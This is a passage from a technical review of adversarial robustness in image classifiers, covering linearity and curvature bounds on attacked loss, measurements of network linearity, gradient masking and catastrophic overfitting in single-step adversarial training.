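$$\delta^{\top}\nabla_x \ell(x) = m - \Delta z_y, \qquad \delta^{\top} G\,\delta = \sum_i p_i\,(\Delta z_i - m)^2$$

The predicted change in loss is the distance of the correct logit's change from the average, and the curvature term is the variance of all the changes. One of the terms in that variance is p_y(Δz_y − m)², which is p_y times the square of the predicted change in loss. The variance is at least as large as any one of its terms, so a steep predicted change forces a large curvature. Hence

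$$p_y\left(\delta^{\top}\nabla_x \ell(x)\right)^2 \le 2\big(\gamma + |e(\delta)|\big)$$

and dividing by p_y and taking the square root gives the limit in the previous section (Proposition C.2 of the paper). Proposition C.1 does the same for squared error, where the limit is 2√(2ℓ(x)(γ + |e(δ)|)). The steps of that proof in fact support a slightly tighter limit, without the 2 under the root.

Because of the square root, γ has to fall a hundredfold to cut the limit on the slope tenfold. Suppose the model gives an image's correct class 90% probability and e(δ) is zero. With γ = 0.1, the slope term is at most 0.47 and the bound on the attacked loss is 0.677, just below log 2. With γ = 0.01, the slope limit falls to 0.15 and the bound to 0.264.

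The weak point is the error term e(δ), which need not be small at the distance of an attack. Qin and colleagues note that approximations based on G tend to work better over larger distances than the ordinary second-order expansion, at least in optimisation. But a network's logits can curve in a way that cancels the curvature of cross-entropy. Consider a two-class model with one input whose loss is 0.5 + 4δ for changes of up to 0.1. Because the loss is a straight line, γ is zero, and the formula without the error term would put the slope term at zero too. The slope term is actually 0.4, so an attacker can raise the loss to 0.9 and flip the label. The size of e(δ) at the edge of the ball is 0.123, and including it raises the limit on the slope term to 0.64, which is correct but too loose to be helpful.

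The proof also shows why the limit fails when γ is measured on the logits. The difference between two logits is linear in those logits, so G is zero.

Part of the conclusion holds without a quadratic approximation, because cross-entropy can't be negative. At the perturbation opposite to FGSM's, the linear approximation to the loss is ℓ(x) minus the slope term. The true loss there is at least zero and at most γ above this value, so the slope term can't exceed ℓ(x) + γ. The attacked loss is then at most 2ℓ(x) + 2γ. For the image with 90% confidence and γ = 0.1, the slope term is at most 0.205, much lower than the 0.47 above. A small γ therefore guarantees robustness if the clean loss is also small. In the straight-line example, the clean loss of 0.5 allowed a steep slope.

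This also restricts when the steep version of the example loss in the previous section, which had a slope term of 10 and a γ of only 0.1, can occur. Cross-entropy could have that shape only if the clean loss were at least 10, and the model would already misclassify an image with a loss that high.

### Curvature in place of γ

γ requires a search over the whole ball. A bound on curvature avoids the search. Suppose that between the clean image and any other point in the ball, the gradient changes by at most L times the distance. L is then a Lipschitz constant of the gradient. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial LassoNet*, write out the standard proof of what follows. The gap between the loss and its linear prediction is the accumulated change of the gradient along the path from x to x + δ:

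$$\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^{\top}\nabla_x \ell(x) = \int_0^1 \big(\nabla_x \ell(x+t\delta) - \nabla_x \ell(x)\big)^{\top}\delta \; dt$$

A fraction t of the way along the perturbation δ, the gradient has changed by at most Lt‖δ‖₂. The integrand is therefore at most Lt‖δ‖₂², and the integral is at most (L/2)‖δ‖₂².

Distance here is Euclidean, and the corners of the pixel box are far away in that sense. With n pixel values, a corner is ε√n from the centre. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, give the resulting bound for boxes, which for the loss reads

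$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta) \le \ell(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L\,n\,\varepsilon^2$$

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the last term is about 1.5 times L. An image with 90% confidence can pass the log 2 test only if L is below 0.39, even if the loss gradient there is zero.

The last term is an upper bound on γ, and it can be far too high because it assumes the direction of strongest curvature is towards a corner of the box. For the loss in the worked example, L is 20, so the term is 0.2, twice the true γ. If the loss of a CIFAR-10 model curved along only one pixel value, the term would be 3,072 times γ.

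Entesari and Fazlyab add a further level, which uses the second derivatives at the clean input and bounds how fast they change. The remainder then grows with the cube of the distance from that input, so the extra computation is worthwhile mainly in small regions. They tested this on a controller for a simulated quadrotor. The controller is a network with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, much smaller than a typical image classifier.

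None of these curvature bounds covers ordinary ReLU networks. The condition on the gradient limits how fast a function's slope can change, but the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Two points on either side of zero can be arbitrarily close together, so no finite L is large enough. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, acknowledge that their basic curvature bound fails for ReLU for this reason. Huang and colleagues mistakenly state that ReLU satisfies the condition because it is Lipschitz continuous, but Lipschitz continuity only limits how steep a function is.

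### The distance to the nearest misclassified input

One can also fix a loss threshold and bound the distance an attacker must move the image to reach it, instead of fixing the ball and bounding the loss. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the CURE penalty, does this for two classes and Euclidean distance. It assumes that the loss is exactly quadratic around the image. Let c be the threshold, log 2, minus the clean loss, and let g be the input gradient. Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the strongest upward curvature in any direction, and let u be the unit vector in that direction.

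A perturbation of length ρ then raises the loss by at most ‖g‖ρ + ½νρ². The attacker needs a rise of at least c, and solving for ρ gives the shortest length that could be enough. For an upper bound, they let the attacker move straight along u and calculate where the loss reaches the threshold. Both distances come from one formula, in which s stands for a slope:

$$D(s) = \frac{\sqrt{s^2 + 2\nu c} - s}{\nu}$$

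The nearest misclassified input is at least D(‖g‖) away and at most D(|gᵀu|).

With a gradient of length 1, room of 1 and a cosine of 0.5 between the gradient and u, the bounds are:

| Curvature ν | Lower bound on distance | Upper bound on distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Both bounds fall as curvature rises if the slope and the clean loss are held fixed. This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect more linear models to be more robust, but it depends on that condition. A larger gradient norm also lowers both bounds.

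Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give a simplified lower bound, c/‖g‖ − 2νc²/‖g‖³, which is correct but useful only when the curvature is small. In the example with ν = 1, it equals −1, while the full formula gives 0.73.

The two bounds are equal when the gradient points along u. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average cosine between the gradient and u was 0.43 for a normally trained network and 0.90 after that network was trained further on adversarial examples. Two random directions would have a cosine of about 0.02. In the example with ν = 1, the upper bound is 43% above the lower one at a cosine of 0.43 and 6% above it at 0.90.

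The analysis so far uses a quadratic model of the loss, and the real loss may reach the threshold at a smaller perturbation. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, solve this problem for smooth networks by replacing the loss with the difference between a wrong logit and the correct one, and ν with a proven constant L. The lower bound keeps the same algebraic form, and its smallest value over all wrong classes is a certificate that no smaller perturbation changes the prediction. It holds for both Euclidean and pixel-wise limits, if L is measured in the matching norm.

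### How the bound can misrank two models

A lower bound on the attacked loss does not always mean a more robust model. Take two models with the same clean loss ℓ₀ at an image, and let the attacker change each of two coordinates by up to 0.1:

| | Model A: ℓ₀ + δ₁ − 10δ₂² | Model B: ℓ₀ + 1.5δ₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope term | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| γ | 0.10 | 0 |
| Bound on the rise | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| True worst rise | 0.10 | 0.15 |

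Model B has the better linearity score and the better bound, but an attacker can increase its loss more. If both are two-class models with ℓ₀ = 0.55, the worst loss is 0.65 for A and 0.70 for B, so an attacker can change B's predicted label but not A's.

The error comes from the absolute value in γ, which penalizes Model A for a harmless downward bend. Finlay and Oberman define their error term without the absolute value. For this image, their term would be zero for Model A, and the bound would be exactly 0.1.

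The bound can still be loose after dropping the absolute value, because it adds two maxima that may occur at different points. Suppose |δ₁| is at most 0.1, and the loss equals ℓ₀ + δ₁ when δ₁ is positive and ℓ₀ + δ₁ + 10δ₁² when it is negative. The slope term and the one-sided error both have a maximum of 0.1, but the first occurs at δ₁ = 0.1 and the second at δ₁ = −0.1. An attacker can't reach both at once, so the loss can rise by at most 0.1, while the bound allows 0.2.

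We can use the lower limit on the worst rise to check whether a ranking of two models is certain. It is certain if the upper limit on one model's attacked loss is below the lower limit on the other's. Model A's rise must be between 0 and 0.2, and Model B's is exactly 0.15, so we can't tell from these numbers alone which is better. A certain ranking requires γ to be small compared with the difference between the models, which is often not the case when their robustness is similar.

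### Why a computed γ is not a certificate

The guarantee assumes the true γ, but the 50-step search that Qin and colleagues use can miss the largest gap, so it returns only a lower bound on γ. With that estimate in place of γ, the result is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound on the adversarial loss.

Suppose an image has a clean loss of 0.4 and a slope term of 0.1, and the search returns γ = 0.1. The total is 0.6, so the image passes. But if the true γ is 0.3, the loss under attack could be as high as 0.8. The share of images that pass with searched values of γ can therefore exceed the true robust accuracy, so it is not a lower bound on that accuracy.

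Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, made the same objection to CLEVER, an earlier score that uses gradients sampled near an image to estimate how large a perturbation must be to fool the model. Goodfellow pointed out that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and that gradient masking made CLEVER overestimate the model's robustness. The search for γ has the same problem because it also follows gradients. If a loss surface is rough enough to make PGD fail, the search for γ can fail too, so both methods may overestimate the same model's robustness. Finlay and Oberman estimate their error term by random sampling and a statistical fit to the largest values, and they accept that the result is only a heuristic measure.

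More computation does not solve this problem in general. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) covers the closely related problem of computing a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant. This is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. For three-layer networks, even approximating the constant to within any fixed factor is NP-hard. These results concern the Lipschitz constant rather than γ, but computing either one requires finding a worst case over a region of inputs.

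The alternative is to overestimate on purpose. Entesari and colleagues build a proven L layer by layer. If one smooth function g feeds into another, f, then in the Euclidean norm the curvature constant of the whole is at most

$$L_{\nabla g}\,L_f + L_{\nabla f}\,L_g^2$$

where L_f and L_g limit how fast the functions themselves change, and L_∇f and L_∇g limit how fast their derivatives change. These products grow quickly. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and a curvature constant of 1, the limit is 6 for two layers, 28 for three and 120 for four, however gently the real network curves. Part of the remedy is to compare other points only with the image in question, instead of comparing all pairs of points. For the function tanh at an input of 2, this lowers the Lipschitz constant from 1 to 0.58.

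Singla and Feizi warn that a curvature bound far above the true curvature makes the certificate vacuous. On small MNIST networks trained to keep their bound low, they could prove they had found the closest adversarial example for 44% of inputs when the network had two layers, but only 20% when it had four.

### Why minimise a bound instead of the loss

Qin and colleagues use γ as a training penalty. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper asked why minimising an upper bound on the rise in loss should work better than minimising the rise itself, as PGD training does. Models A and B show why this is a good question. Minimising the bound would remove Model A's harmless downward bend, possibly in exchange for a steeper slope.

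The paper concedes that training on the worst attack would be effective if PGD found it every time, but argues that finding it takes too much computation. A sufficiently strong attack on ImageNet takes about 30 gradient steps for each weight update. With only one or two steps, the network can reduce its training loss by bending the loss surface until the short attack fails, while adversarial examples remain in the ball. A penalty on γ discourages this bending. It also makes the next search easier, since a few steps are enough to find the worst point on a nearly straight surface.

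This is a sound argument for using the bound when computation is limited, but it doesn't show that the bound is a better target than the true worst loss. The search for γ can also be too short. A network trained with one search step had 1.6% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 44.5% for one trained with two.

Another reviewer pointed out that the training penalty differs from the bound. Proposition 4.1 has to hold for every perturbation, so it uses the full slope term, ε‖∇ₓℓ‖₁. The penalty uses the slope only along the perturbation where the linear prediction is furthest off. In the worked loss, the error of the linear prediction depends only on δ₂, so the search leaves δ₁ at its starting value, and the slope penalty can be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. A network can therefore reach a low training penalty while its slope term, and so the bound, stays high. The authors replied that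 they had tried penalising the Euclidean length of the whole gradient and found it less effective.

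## How linear trained networks are at the distance of an attack

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. By 2019, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and Qin and colleagues had made networks more robust by training them to be more linear. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the damage an attacker can do depends on the slope as well as on the linearity error. How close trained networks come to linear at the distance of an attack is a separate, empirical question, and the published measurements appear to contradict each other.

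### The case for blaming linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the linearity of deep networks, whereas earlier researchers had guessed that extreme nonlinearity was the cause. They argued that engineers build networks from parts that behave linearly because gradient descent trains such parts easily. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, and people tune networks with S-shaped units so that the units stay near the middle of the curve, where it is almost straight. Such a network should share the weakness of a linear classifier, in which thousands of tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output.

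Part of their evidence was that FGSM, which uses a single gradient, caused an 87.15% error rate on a CIFAR-10 network. This is weak support for linearity because FGSM works whenever the loss is high enough at the end of the step, even if it doesn't rise linearly along the way. In a more direct test, they moved one MNIST digit along its FGSM direction and recorded all ten logits. The logits changed in a visibly piecewise-linear way as the step grew, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of step sizes.

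They also gave a deep network's adversarial examples to simpler models. When a linear classifier and the deep network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. An RBF network, whose units respond only near a stored point, matched the deep network's wrong class in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. The deep network's mistakes resembled those of a linear model, at least on MNIST.

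### Flat near the data

Goodfellow and colleagues called for models "whose behavior is more locally stable", not for networks that bend sharply around each image. They noted that a deep network, unlike a linear one, can be constant near every training point and still give different points different outputs. A constant function is linear with a slope of zero, so inside the ball their ideal network also minimises any penalty on γ and the slope.

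Suppose a score with one input x must be −1 at x = 0 and +1 at x = 1. A straight line through both points has a slope of 2, so an attacker who can move x by 0.3 lowers the score at x = 1 from 1 to 0.4. If a second function stays flat within 0.3 of each point and climbs steeply in between, the same attacker can't lower its score. Both functions have γ = 0 at radius 0.3, but the second must be nonlinear elsewhere to be flat near the data.

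The bound in the previous section also shows that the loss of a network with ordinary training can't be close to linear across the 8/255 ball. The attacked loss is at most 2ℓ(x) + 2γ, where ℓ(x) is the clean loss, so γ is at least half the attacked loss, minus ℓ(x). A network that puts 99% on the correct class has a clean loss of 0.01. To change the label, an attack must raise the loss to at least 0.693, so γ must be at least about 0.34. Networks with ordinary training are very confident on most images, and attacks at 8/255 change the label on nearly all of them.

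A network's logits can be linear even when its loss is not. For example, a two-class linear classifier with 99% confidence has a margin of about 4.6. If an attack lowers that margin by 5, the loss rises to 0.92, whereas extrapolating linearly from the input gradient gives 0.06. The linear explanation is therefore best read as a claim about a network's outputs, which are what the following studies measure.

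### Counting bends on the way to an adversarial example

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the strictest form of the explanation, in which an image and its adversarial example lie on the same linear piece of the network. They measured density as the number of pieces along a line divided by the line's length. For one CIFAR-10 image of a bird, which the network classified as a "cat" after an FGSM attack, the density was 212.6 towards the adversarial example and 129.5 in a random direction. In the slides for their 2019 conference talk, they say the area around an image often has thousands of pieces.

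They repeated the count on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained with ordinary training, PGD training and DiffAI, which trains on computed bounds that hold for every perturbation in the ball. The table gives median ratios. In the last two columns, a value above 1 means that the ordinary network bends more often than the robust one.

| Training | FGSM vs random line, MNIST | FGSM vs random line, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary vs this network, MNIST | Ordinary vs this network, CIFAR-10 |
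|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 | 1.78 | – | – |
| PGD | 1.22 | 1.84 | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| DiffAI | 0.98 | 1.67 | 3.05 | 3.37 |

On CIFAR-10, lines towards FGSM examples had clearly more bends than random lines for all three kinds of training. On MNIST the difference was smaller, and there was none with DiffAI training.

Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that adversarial training tends to make networks more linear. Their DiffAI results support this strongly, but their PGD results support it only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the PGD-trained networks had slightly more bends than the ordinary ones, both towards FGSM examples and in random directions. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer bends cause robustness, result from it, or whether both have a common cause.

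These counts refute the strict version of the explanation, which Goodfellow and colleagues never needed. They described their own logits as piecewise linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that an attack needs only a reasonably constant gradient, so they also measured how much the gradient changes. The change of more than 250% reported earlier is a much more serious objection than the number of bends.

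A large relative change in the gradient doesn't prove that the output leaves its predicted path along the line, because the change in output along a line depends only on the part of the gradient that points along it. If the gradient gains a new component perpendicular to the line and 2.5 times as long as the original gradient, the relative change is 250%, but the output along the line is still exactly what the starting gradient predicts. With thousands of inputs, a change in the gradient can easily be mostly perpendicular to any one line, so the large gradient changes are compatible with the straight logit paths in the MNIST example. The perpendicular part does affect the best direction for the next step, so an attacker who recomputes the gradient can do better than FGSM.

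The average is also sensitive to images whose starting gradient is close to zero, because each change is measured relative to that gradient. The counting method works only on piecewise-linear networks, so it can't handle a standard vision transformer, which uses smooth functions. It also took over an hour on large ImageNet networks.

### Three distance scales in random networks

The best theoretical support for the linear explanation concerns networks that nobody has trained. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study a network with d inputs, k hidden units and one output:

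$$f(x) = \frac{a_1\,\psi(w_1 \cdot x) + \dots + a_k\,\psi(w_k \cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The sign of f is the predicted class, and ψ is the activation function, such as ReLU. Each of a₁ to a_k is randomly +1 or −1, and each of w₁ to w_k is a random vector of length about 1. Inputs have Euclidean length √d, which is about 55 for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

With these choices, the output and the length of its gradient stay roughly the same size as d grows. A step of roughly constant length along the gradient is therefore enough to change the sign of f, and for large d this step is tiny compared with the input. For a smooth ψ, the second derivative in any direction is at most about 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, so moving a distance R changes the gradient by at most about R/√d, which is small until R approaches √d.

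This gives three distance scales, including the microscopic and mesoscopic ones mentioned earlier:

- At the macroscopic scale, perturbations are comparable in length to √d, and f may be very complicated.
- At the mesoscopic scale, perturbations are much shorter than √d. The gradient changes by only a small fraction of its length, so f is almost linear. Adversarial examples are at this scale.
- At the microscopic scale, which matters only for ReLU, perturbations are much shorter than 1. Second derivatives are no help there, so the proof counts how many units switch.

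If the linear approximation at x gives a change of η in f for a step along the gradient, the actual change differs from η by at most |η| times the largest relative change in the gradient within that distance. In the proof, Bubeck and colleagues choose a step with |η| at least ten times |f(x)| and show that the gradient changes by at most 10%, so the step must change the sign of f.

For a ReLU network of this kind with 3,072 inputs, these formulas put the nearest sign change at a distance of about 0.67 for a typical input, or 1.2% of the input's length. A perturbation of length 1 in a random direction switches about 0.6% of the hidden units and changes the gradient by about 11%. The network is "almost linear" in the sense that its gradient changes, but not enough to prevent an attack from changing the label.

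The formal ReLU theorem is much weaker at realistic sizes than this estimate suggests. It requires the network to be wide enough relative to d, but not too wide. If its unspecified constants equal 1 and a failure rate of 37% is acceptable, then at d = 3,072 it requires at least 198,000 hidden units and at most about 80, so no network qualifies. The experiments are better evidence at these sizes. Bubeck and colleagues drew 10,000 combinations of random network and input for each setting. With one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and units, a single gradient step of suitable length changed the output's sign every time. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way once they were large enough.

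*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) extends the two-layer result to a wider class of activation functions. As the number of inputs and units grows, the step that flips the sign of the network's output becomes negligible relative to the input.

So linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples in random networks, whose slope is steep relative to their margin. Training changes both the slope and the margin, and the random-network theorems guarantee nothing about trained networks.

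### Gradient change in two robust networks

Melamed and colleagues prove a related theorem for a trained two-layer network in which gradient descent changes only the first layer's weights. The theorem assumes that the training images lie in a flat subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space, and that the perturbation is perpendicular to that subspace. The activation must also be smooth, with a slope that never falls below some positive number, which excludes ordinary ReLU but allows a smoothed leaky ReLU. Under these assumptions, the theorem limits how much the perpendicular part of the gradient can change.

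The proof works because each update to a first-layer weight vector is a combination of training images, so the part of the vector perpendicular to the subspace those images span keeps its random starting value. In effect, the theorem applies the random-network argument to this untrained part, so it can't show that the trained part is linear.

The guarantee is also loose. With 3,000 perpendicular dimensions, 3,000 hidden units and an activation whose slope changes at a rate of at most 1, the theorem allows a perturbation of length 1 to change the gradient by up to 1.3, but it guarantees a starting gradient of only about 1 at best. With 150,000 perpendicular dimensions and 150,000 hidden units, the allowed change falls to about 0.2.

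The two networks that Melamed and colleagues measured are more realistic, and both were adversarially trained. One is Swin-L, a large vision transformer for ImageNet with 59.90% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The other is a WideResNet with 38.83% at 8/255 on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. For each test image, they computed their measure of relative gradient change once along a random direction and once along the gradient.

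They describe the total change in random directions as very small for both networks, with little variation between images. Along the gradient, the change in each of the 100 steps is still small, but the changes accumulate, so the total is larger and varies much more. They plot these results as curves and set no percentage below which a network counts as almost linear. Their formal definition can't provide one, because it describes what happens as the number of inputs grows without limit.

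The gradient result is less reassuring than it looks because the adversarial step is shorter than the random one. The random step changes every pixel value by the full ε. The adversarial step is the gradient scaled so that its largest entry equals ε, so most pixel values change by much less. If the gradient's entries followed a bell curve, this step would be only about a quarter as long as the random one. The gradient still changes more over the adversarial step, and a full FGSM step could change it further.

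Melamed and colleagues also note that the average change is nearly the same for both networks, although an ImageNet input has 49 times as many values. They take this as a sign that the almost-linear behaviour extends to adversarial directions in high dimensions. But the two networks differ in architecture and ε as well as in input size. Also, when ε is fixed, the distance from the input to a corner of the ball grows in proportion to √d. In the random ReLU network above, moving to a random corner at 8/255 changes the gradient by about 14% whatever the dimension. A constant value across input sizes is therefore expected at a fixed ε and doesn't show that the network becomes more linear as inputs grow.

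In another experiment, they compared the logits along the path from a clean image to an adversarial example with the straight lines predicted by the clean image's gradients. For the images they show, the two are similar but not identical. The logits were visibly less linear for an ImageNet image that AutoAttack failed to fool. They conjecture that the logits of hard-to-attack images are less linear in adversarial directions, and that these images cause the large variation in the gradient measurements. If so, the images with less linear logits would be the more robust ones within a single robust model, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur found the opposite pattern when comparing models on CIFAR-10.

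### Predicting which class is most vulnerable

MALT, the attack that Melamed and colleagues built on this idea, provides indirect evidence. AutoAttack's targeted attacks aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. In a linear classifier, those are not always the easiest classes to reach. The shortest perturbation that makes class i overtake the predicted class c has Euclidean length

$$\frac{z_c - z_i}{\|\nabla_x z_c - \nabla_x z_i\|_2}$$

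The numerator is the gap to close, and the denominator is how fast it closes. A class that trails by 5 with a closing speed of 5 is only 1 away, while a class that trails by 2 with a speed of 1 is 2 away. MALT computes this ratio at the clean image for the 100 highest-ranked wrong classes and then runs a 100-step attack on the nine closest. (For a pixel-wise limit, the exact divisor would be the L1 norm.)

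MALT succeeded on two ImageNet images where AutoAttack failed, by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits. Across nine robust models, Melamed and colleagues report that accuracy under MALT is 0 to 0.07 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack, and that MALT uses about a fifth of the computation on ImageNet.

The difference in accuracy is too small to be strong evidence about linearity. Under the same attack, Swin-L kept 59.84% accuracy when MALT chose the target classes and 59.94% when the targets were the classes with the nine highest logits, a difference of five images out of 5,000. The CIFAR-100 results for MALT are also the best of five runs per model. Better evidence is that successful attacks on Swin-L were concentrated much more heavily on the top-ranked class when the classes were ranked by MALT rather than by logit.

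This shows that gradients at the clean image still contain useful information about the edge of the ball. The result requires only that the classes stay in roughly the same order, which is a much weaker condition than predicting each logit accurately. MALT uses the linear approximation only to choose targets, and it recomputes the gradient at every step of the attack that follows.

### Where the linear picture holds

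The studies that reported a gradient change of over 250% and an "almost linear" network measured different things. Sotoudeh and Thakur followed full FGSM steps in small convolutional and other piecewise-linear networks, including ordinary ones. Melamed and colleagues followed shorter gradient steps in two large networks that already had strong adversarial training. Neither study separates the effect of training from those of architecture and step length. That would require measuring an ordinary and a robust version of the same architecture along the same perturbations. Melamed and colleagues list the link between almost-linearity and robustness as an open question.

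The linear approximation is most accurate for robust networks in random directions, out to the usual ε of 4/255 or 8/255. Towards an adversarial example, it is accurate enough in these networks to rank the likely target classes, but there is no comparable evidence that it accurately predicts the final logits or the best perturbation. For ordinary networks at the same radii, a perturbation computed from one gradient usually changes the label, even though the gradient may be very different by the end of the step. Their vulnerability is evidence that the loss rises steeply somewhere in the ball, which can happen without the network being linear throughout it.

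## How loss of linearity misleads PGD and single-step training

An attack that uses a single gradient is usually enough to fool a network with ordinary training. Training on such attacks takes little compute and often makes the network robust at first. Later, the loss surface bends so much that the gradient at the image no longer leads to adversarial examples, so the attack fails even though they still exist.

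### How a bent surface defeats a weak attack

As the third section showed, FGSM comes within 2γ of the worst loss, so it finds the worst perturbation on a linear loss but has no useful guarantee when γ is large. Suppose the loss along the FGSM perturbation is

$$\ell(t) = 0.1 + 4t(1-t), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

where t = 0 is the clean image and t = 1 is the FGSM example, with every pixel value 8/255 from its original. The slope at the clean image is 4, so a straight line predicts a loss of 4.1 at the FGSM example. The actual loss there is 0.1, the same as on the clean image, so γ is at least 4. Halfway along, the loss is 1.1. In a two-class model, any loss above 0.693 means a wrong label, so the model is wrong from 18% to 82% of the way. An evaluator using only FGSM would count this image as robust. PGD with steps a quarter as long would find an error at its first step.

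This is gradient masking. The gradient here is large but misleading, whereas in the first section's example, multiplying the logits by 1,000 made it vanish. Smaller steps help when the loss surface has one broad hump, but many small peaks can trap PGD too, because each step follows only the slope at the current point.

Single-step training can produce such a surface. Each weight update lowers the loss at the FGSM example, but the training objective doesn't favour lowering it throughout the ball over lowering it only near that point. Once the surface bends, FGSM examples become weaker, and the next update trains on them while the hump in the middle stays. A multi-step attack would land on the hump, so the model would train on that point.

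Teymourian and colleagues observed this pattern in a network that had lost its robustness during FGSM training. When they attacked it with FGSM steps of many sizes, accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They call this "epsilon overfitting", meaning that the network resists perturbations of the size used in training but fails on smaller ones in the same direction.

Accuracy under attack can exceed clean accuracy, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. In one experiment, a WideResNet trained with a randomised version of FGSM correctly classified 84.1% of clean images and 92.1% of FGSM examples, but only 0.06% of ten-step PGD examples.

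### The step-count experiment

To see how many attack steps training needs to avoid this, Qin and colleagues trained five copies of a large network, WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, changing only the number of PGD steps in the training attack. They tracked γ on the training images throughout training, then measured robust accuracy on the test images with an attack that targets each wrong class in turn, taking 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points.

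| PGD steps in training | Typical size of γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | about 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | about 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

The values of γ are orders of magnitude, not exact averages. They separate all the failed networks from the successful ones, by a factor of about a hundred. Clean accuracy is a much weaker sign of failure, since the one-step network is only about three points below the best.

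Even if γ falls steadily from four steps to sixteen, this experiment can't show that the lower value brings any extra robustness among the three successful networks. Their robust accuracies span 0.23 percentage points, or 23 of the 10,000 test images, and repeated runs of the same training method often differ by more than that. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, for example, found a standard deviation of 0.79 points over five runs of ten-step PGD training.

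The bound from the third section helps explain why. Under this bound, the attacked loss is at most 2ℓ(x) + 2γ, where ℓ(x) is the clean loss. This is too loose to guarantee the label of any image when γ = 10, but when γ = 0.1 it guarantees that the prediction stays correct under attack if the model gives the correct class at least 79% probability on the clean image. For less confident predictions, the outcome depends on the clean loss and the slope, which γ doesn't measure.

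Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a smaller ResNet-18 with two steps at the same ε, and it kept 48.43% accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, so the table doesn't establish that training needs at least four steps. They suggest that the difference may come partly from their learning rate, which rises and then falls over a short training run and can have the same effect as stopping early. They also point to their step size of ε/2 and their use of the gradient's sign, where Qin and colleagues used the Adam optimiser. At ε = 16/255, however, their two-step training became unreliable, averaging 9.92% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 14 points over five runs. Whether the loss surface stays nearly linear depends on the whole training recipe, not just the number of steps.

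### Catastrophic overfitting

In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter gave the name catastrophic overfitting to a failure of single-step training in which accuracy under PGD falls to near zero, often within one pass through the training data (an epoch). The name is slightly misleading because the network overfits to the single-step attack, and so fails under PGD on training images as well as test images.

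Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked one such collapse in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23 of 30, its test accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD but rose from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM. Within the same epoch, gradient alignment, the cosine between the input gradients at an image and at a random nearby point, fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Before the collapse, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the average FGSM loss by more than 5%, so the single-step attack had been nearly as strong as the multi-step one. Afterwards, the FGSM and PGD perturbations pointed in almost unrelated directions.

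The sudden fall in alignment is more informative than its level. During ten-step PGD training, alignment also declines, but gradually, and the network stays robust. An untrained ResNet-18 has an alignment of 0.85, although its predictions are no better than guesses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove a related result for a simpler network with one convolutional layer, random weights and sufficiently many filters and image patches. Its alignment is at least 0.5 at any ε, and close to 1 when ε is small compared with the pixel values. This helps explain why FGSM training begins well, because the random network it starts from is nearly linear across the ball.

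### One filter that breaks alignment

They reproduced the collapse in a network small enough to inspect, to see what changes inside it. The network has a single convolutional layer with four 3 × 3 filters, followed by ReLU units and one layer that combines their outputs. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixel values in each 3 × 3 patch of the image. With FGSM training at 10/255, this network collapsed around epoch 6, and PGD accuracy and alignment again fell at the same time.

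One of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine-grained noise. After the collapse, its weights and the weights applied to its output kept growing, while those of the other filters did not. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

The ReLU units explain how a single filter can do this. On a clean image, the filter's output is negative at most positions, so most of its ReLU units are off. Random noise of size ε pushes nearly half of them on. If the filter dominates the network and all positions carry equal weight, the cosine between the two gradients is

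$$\cos = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}$$

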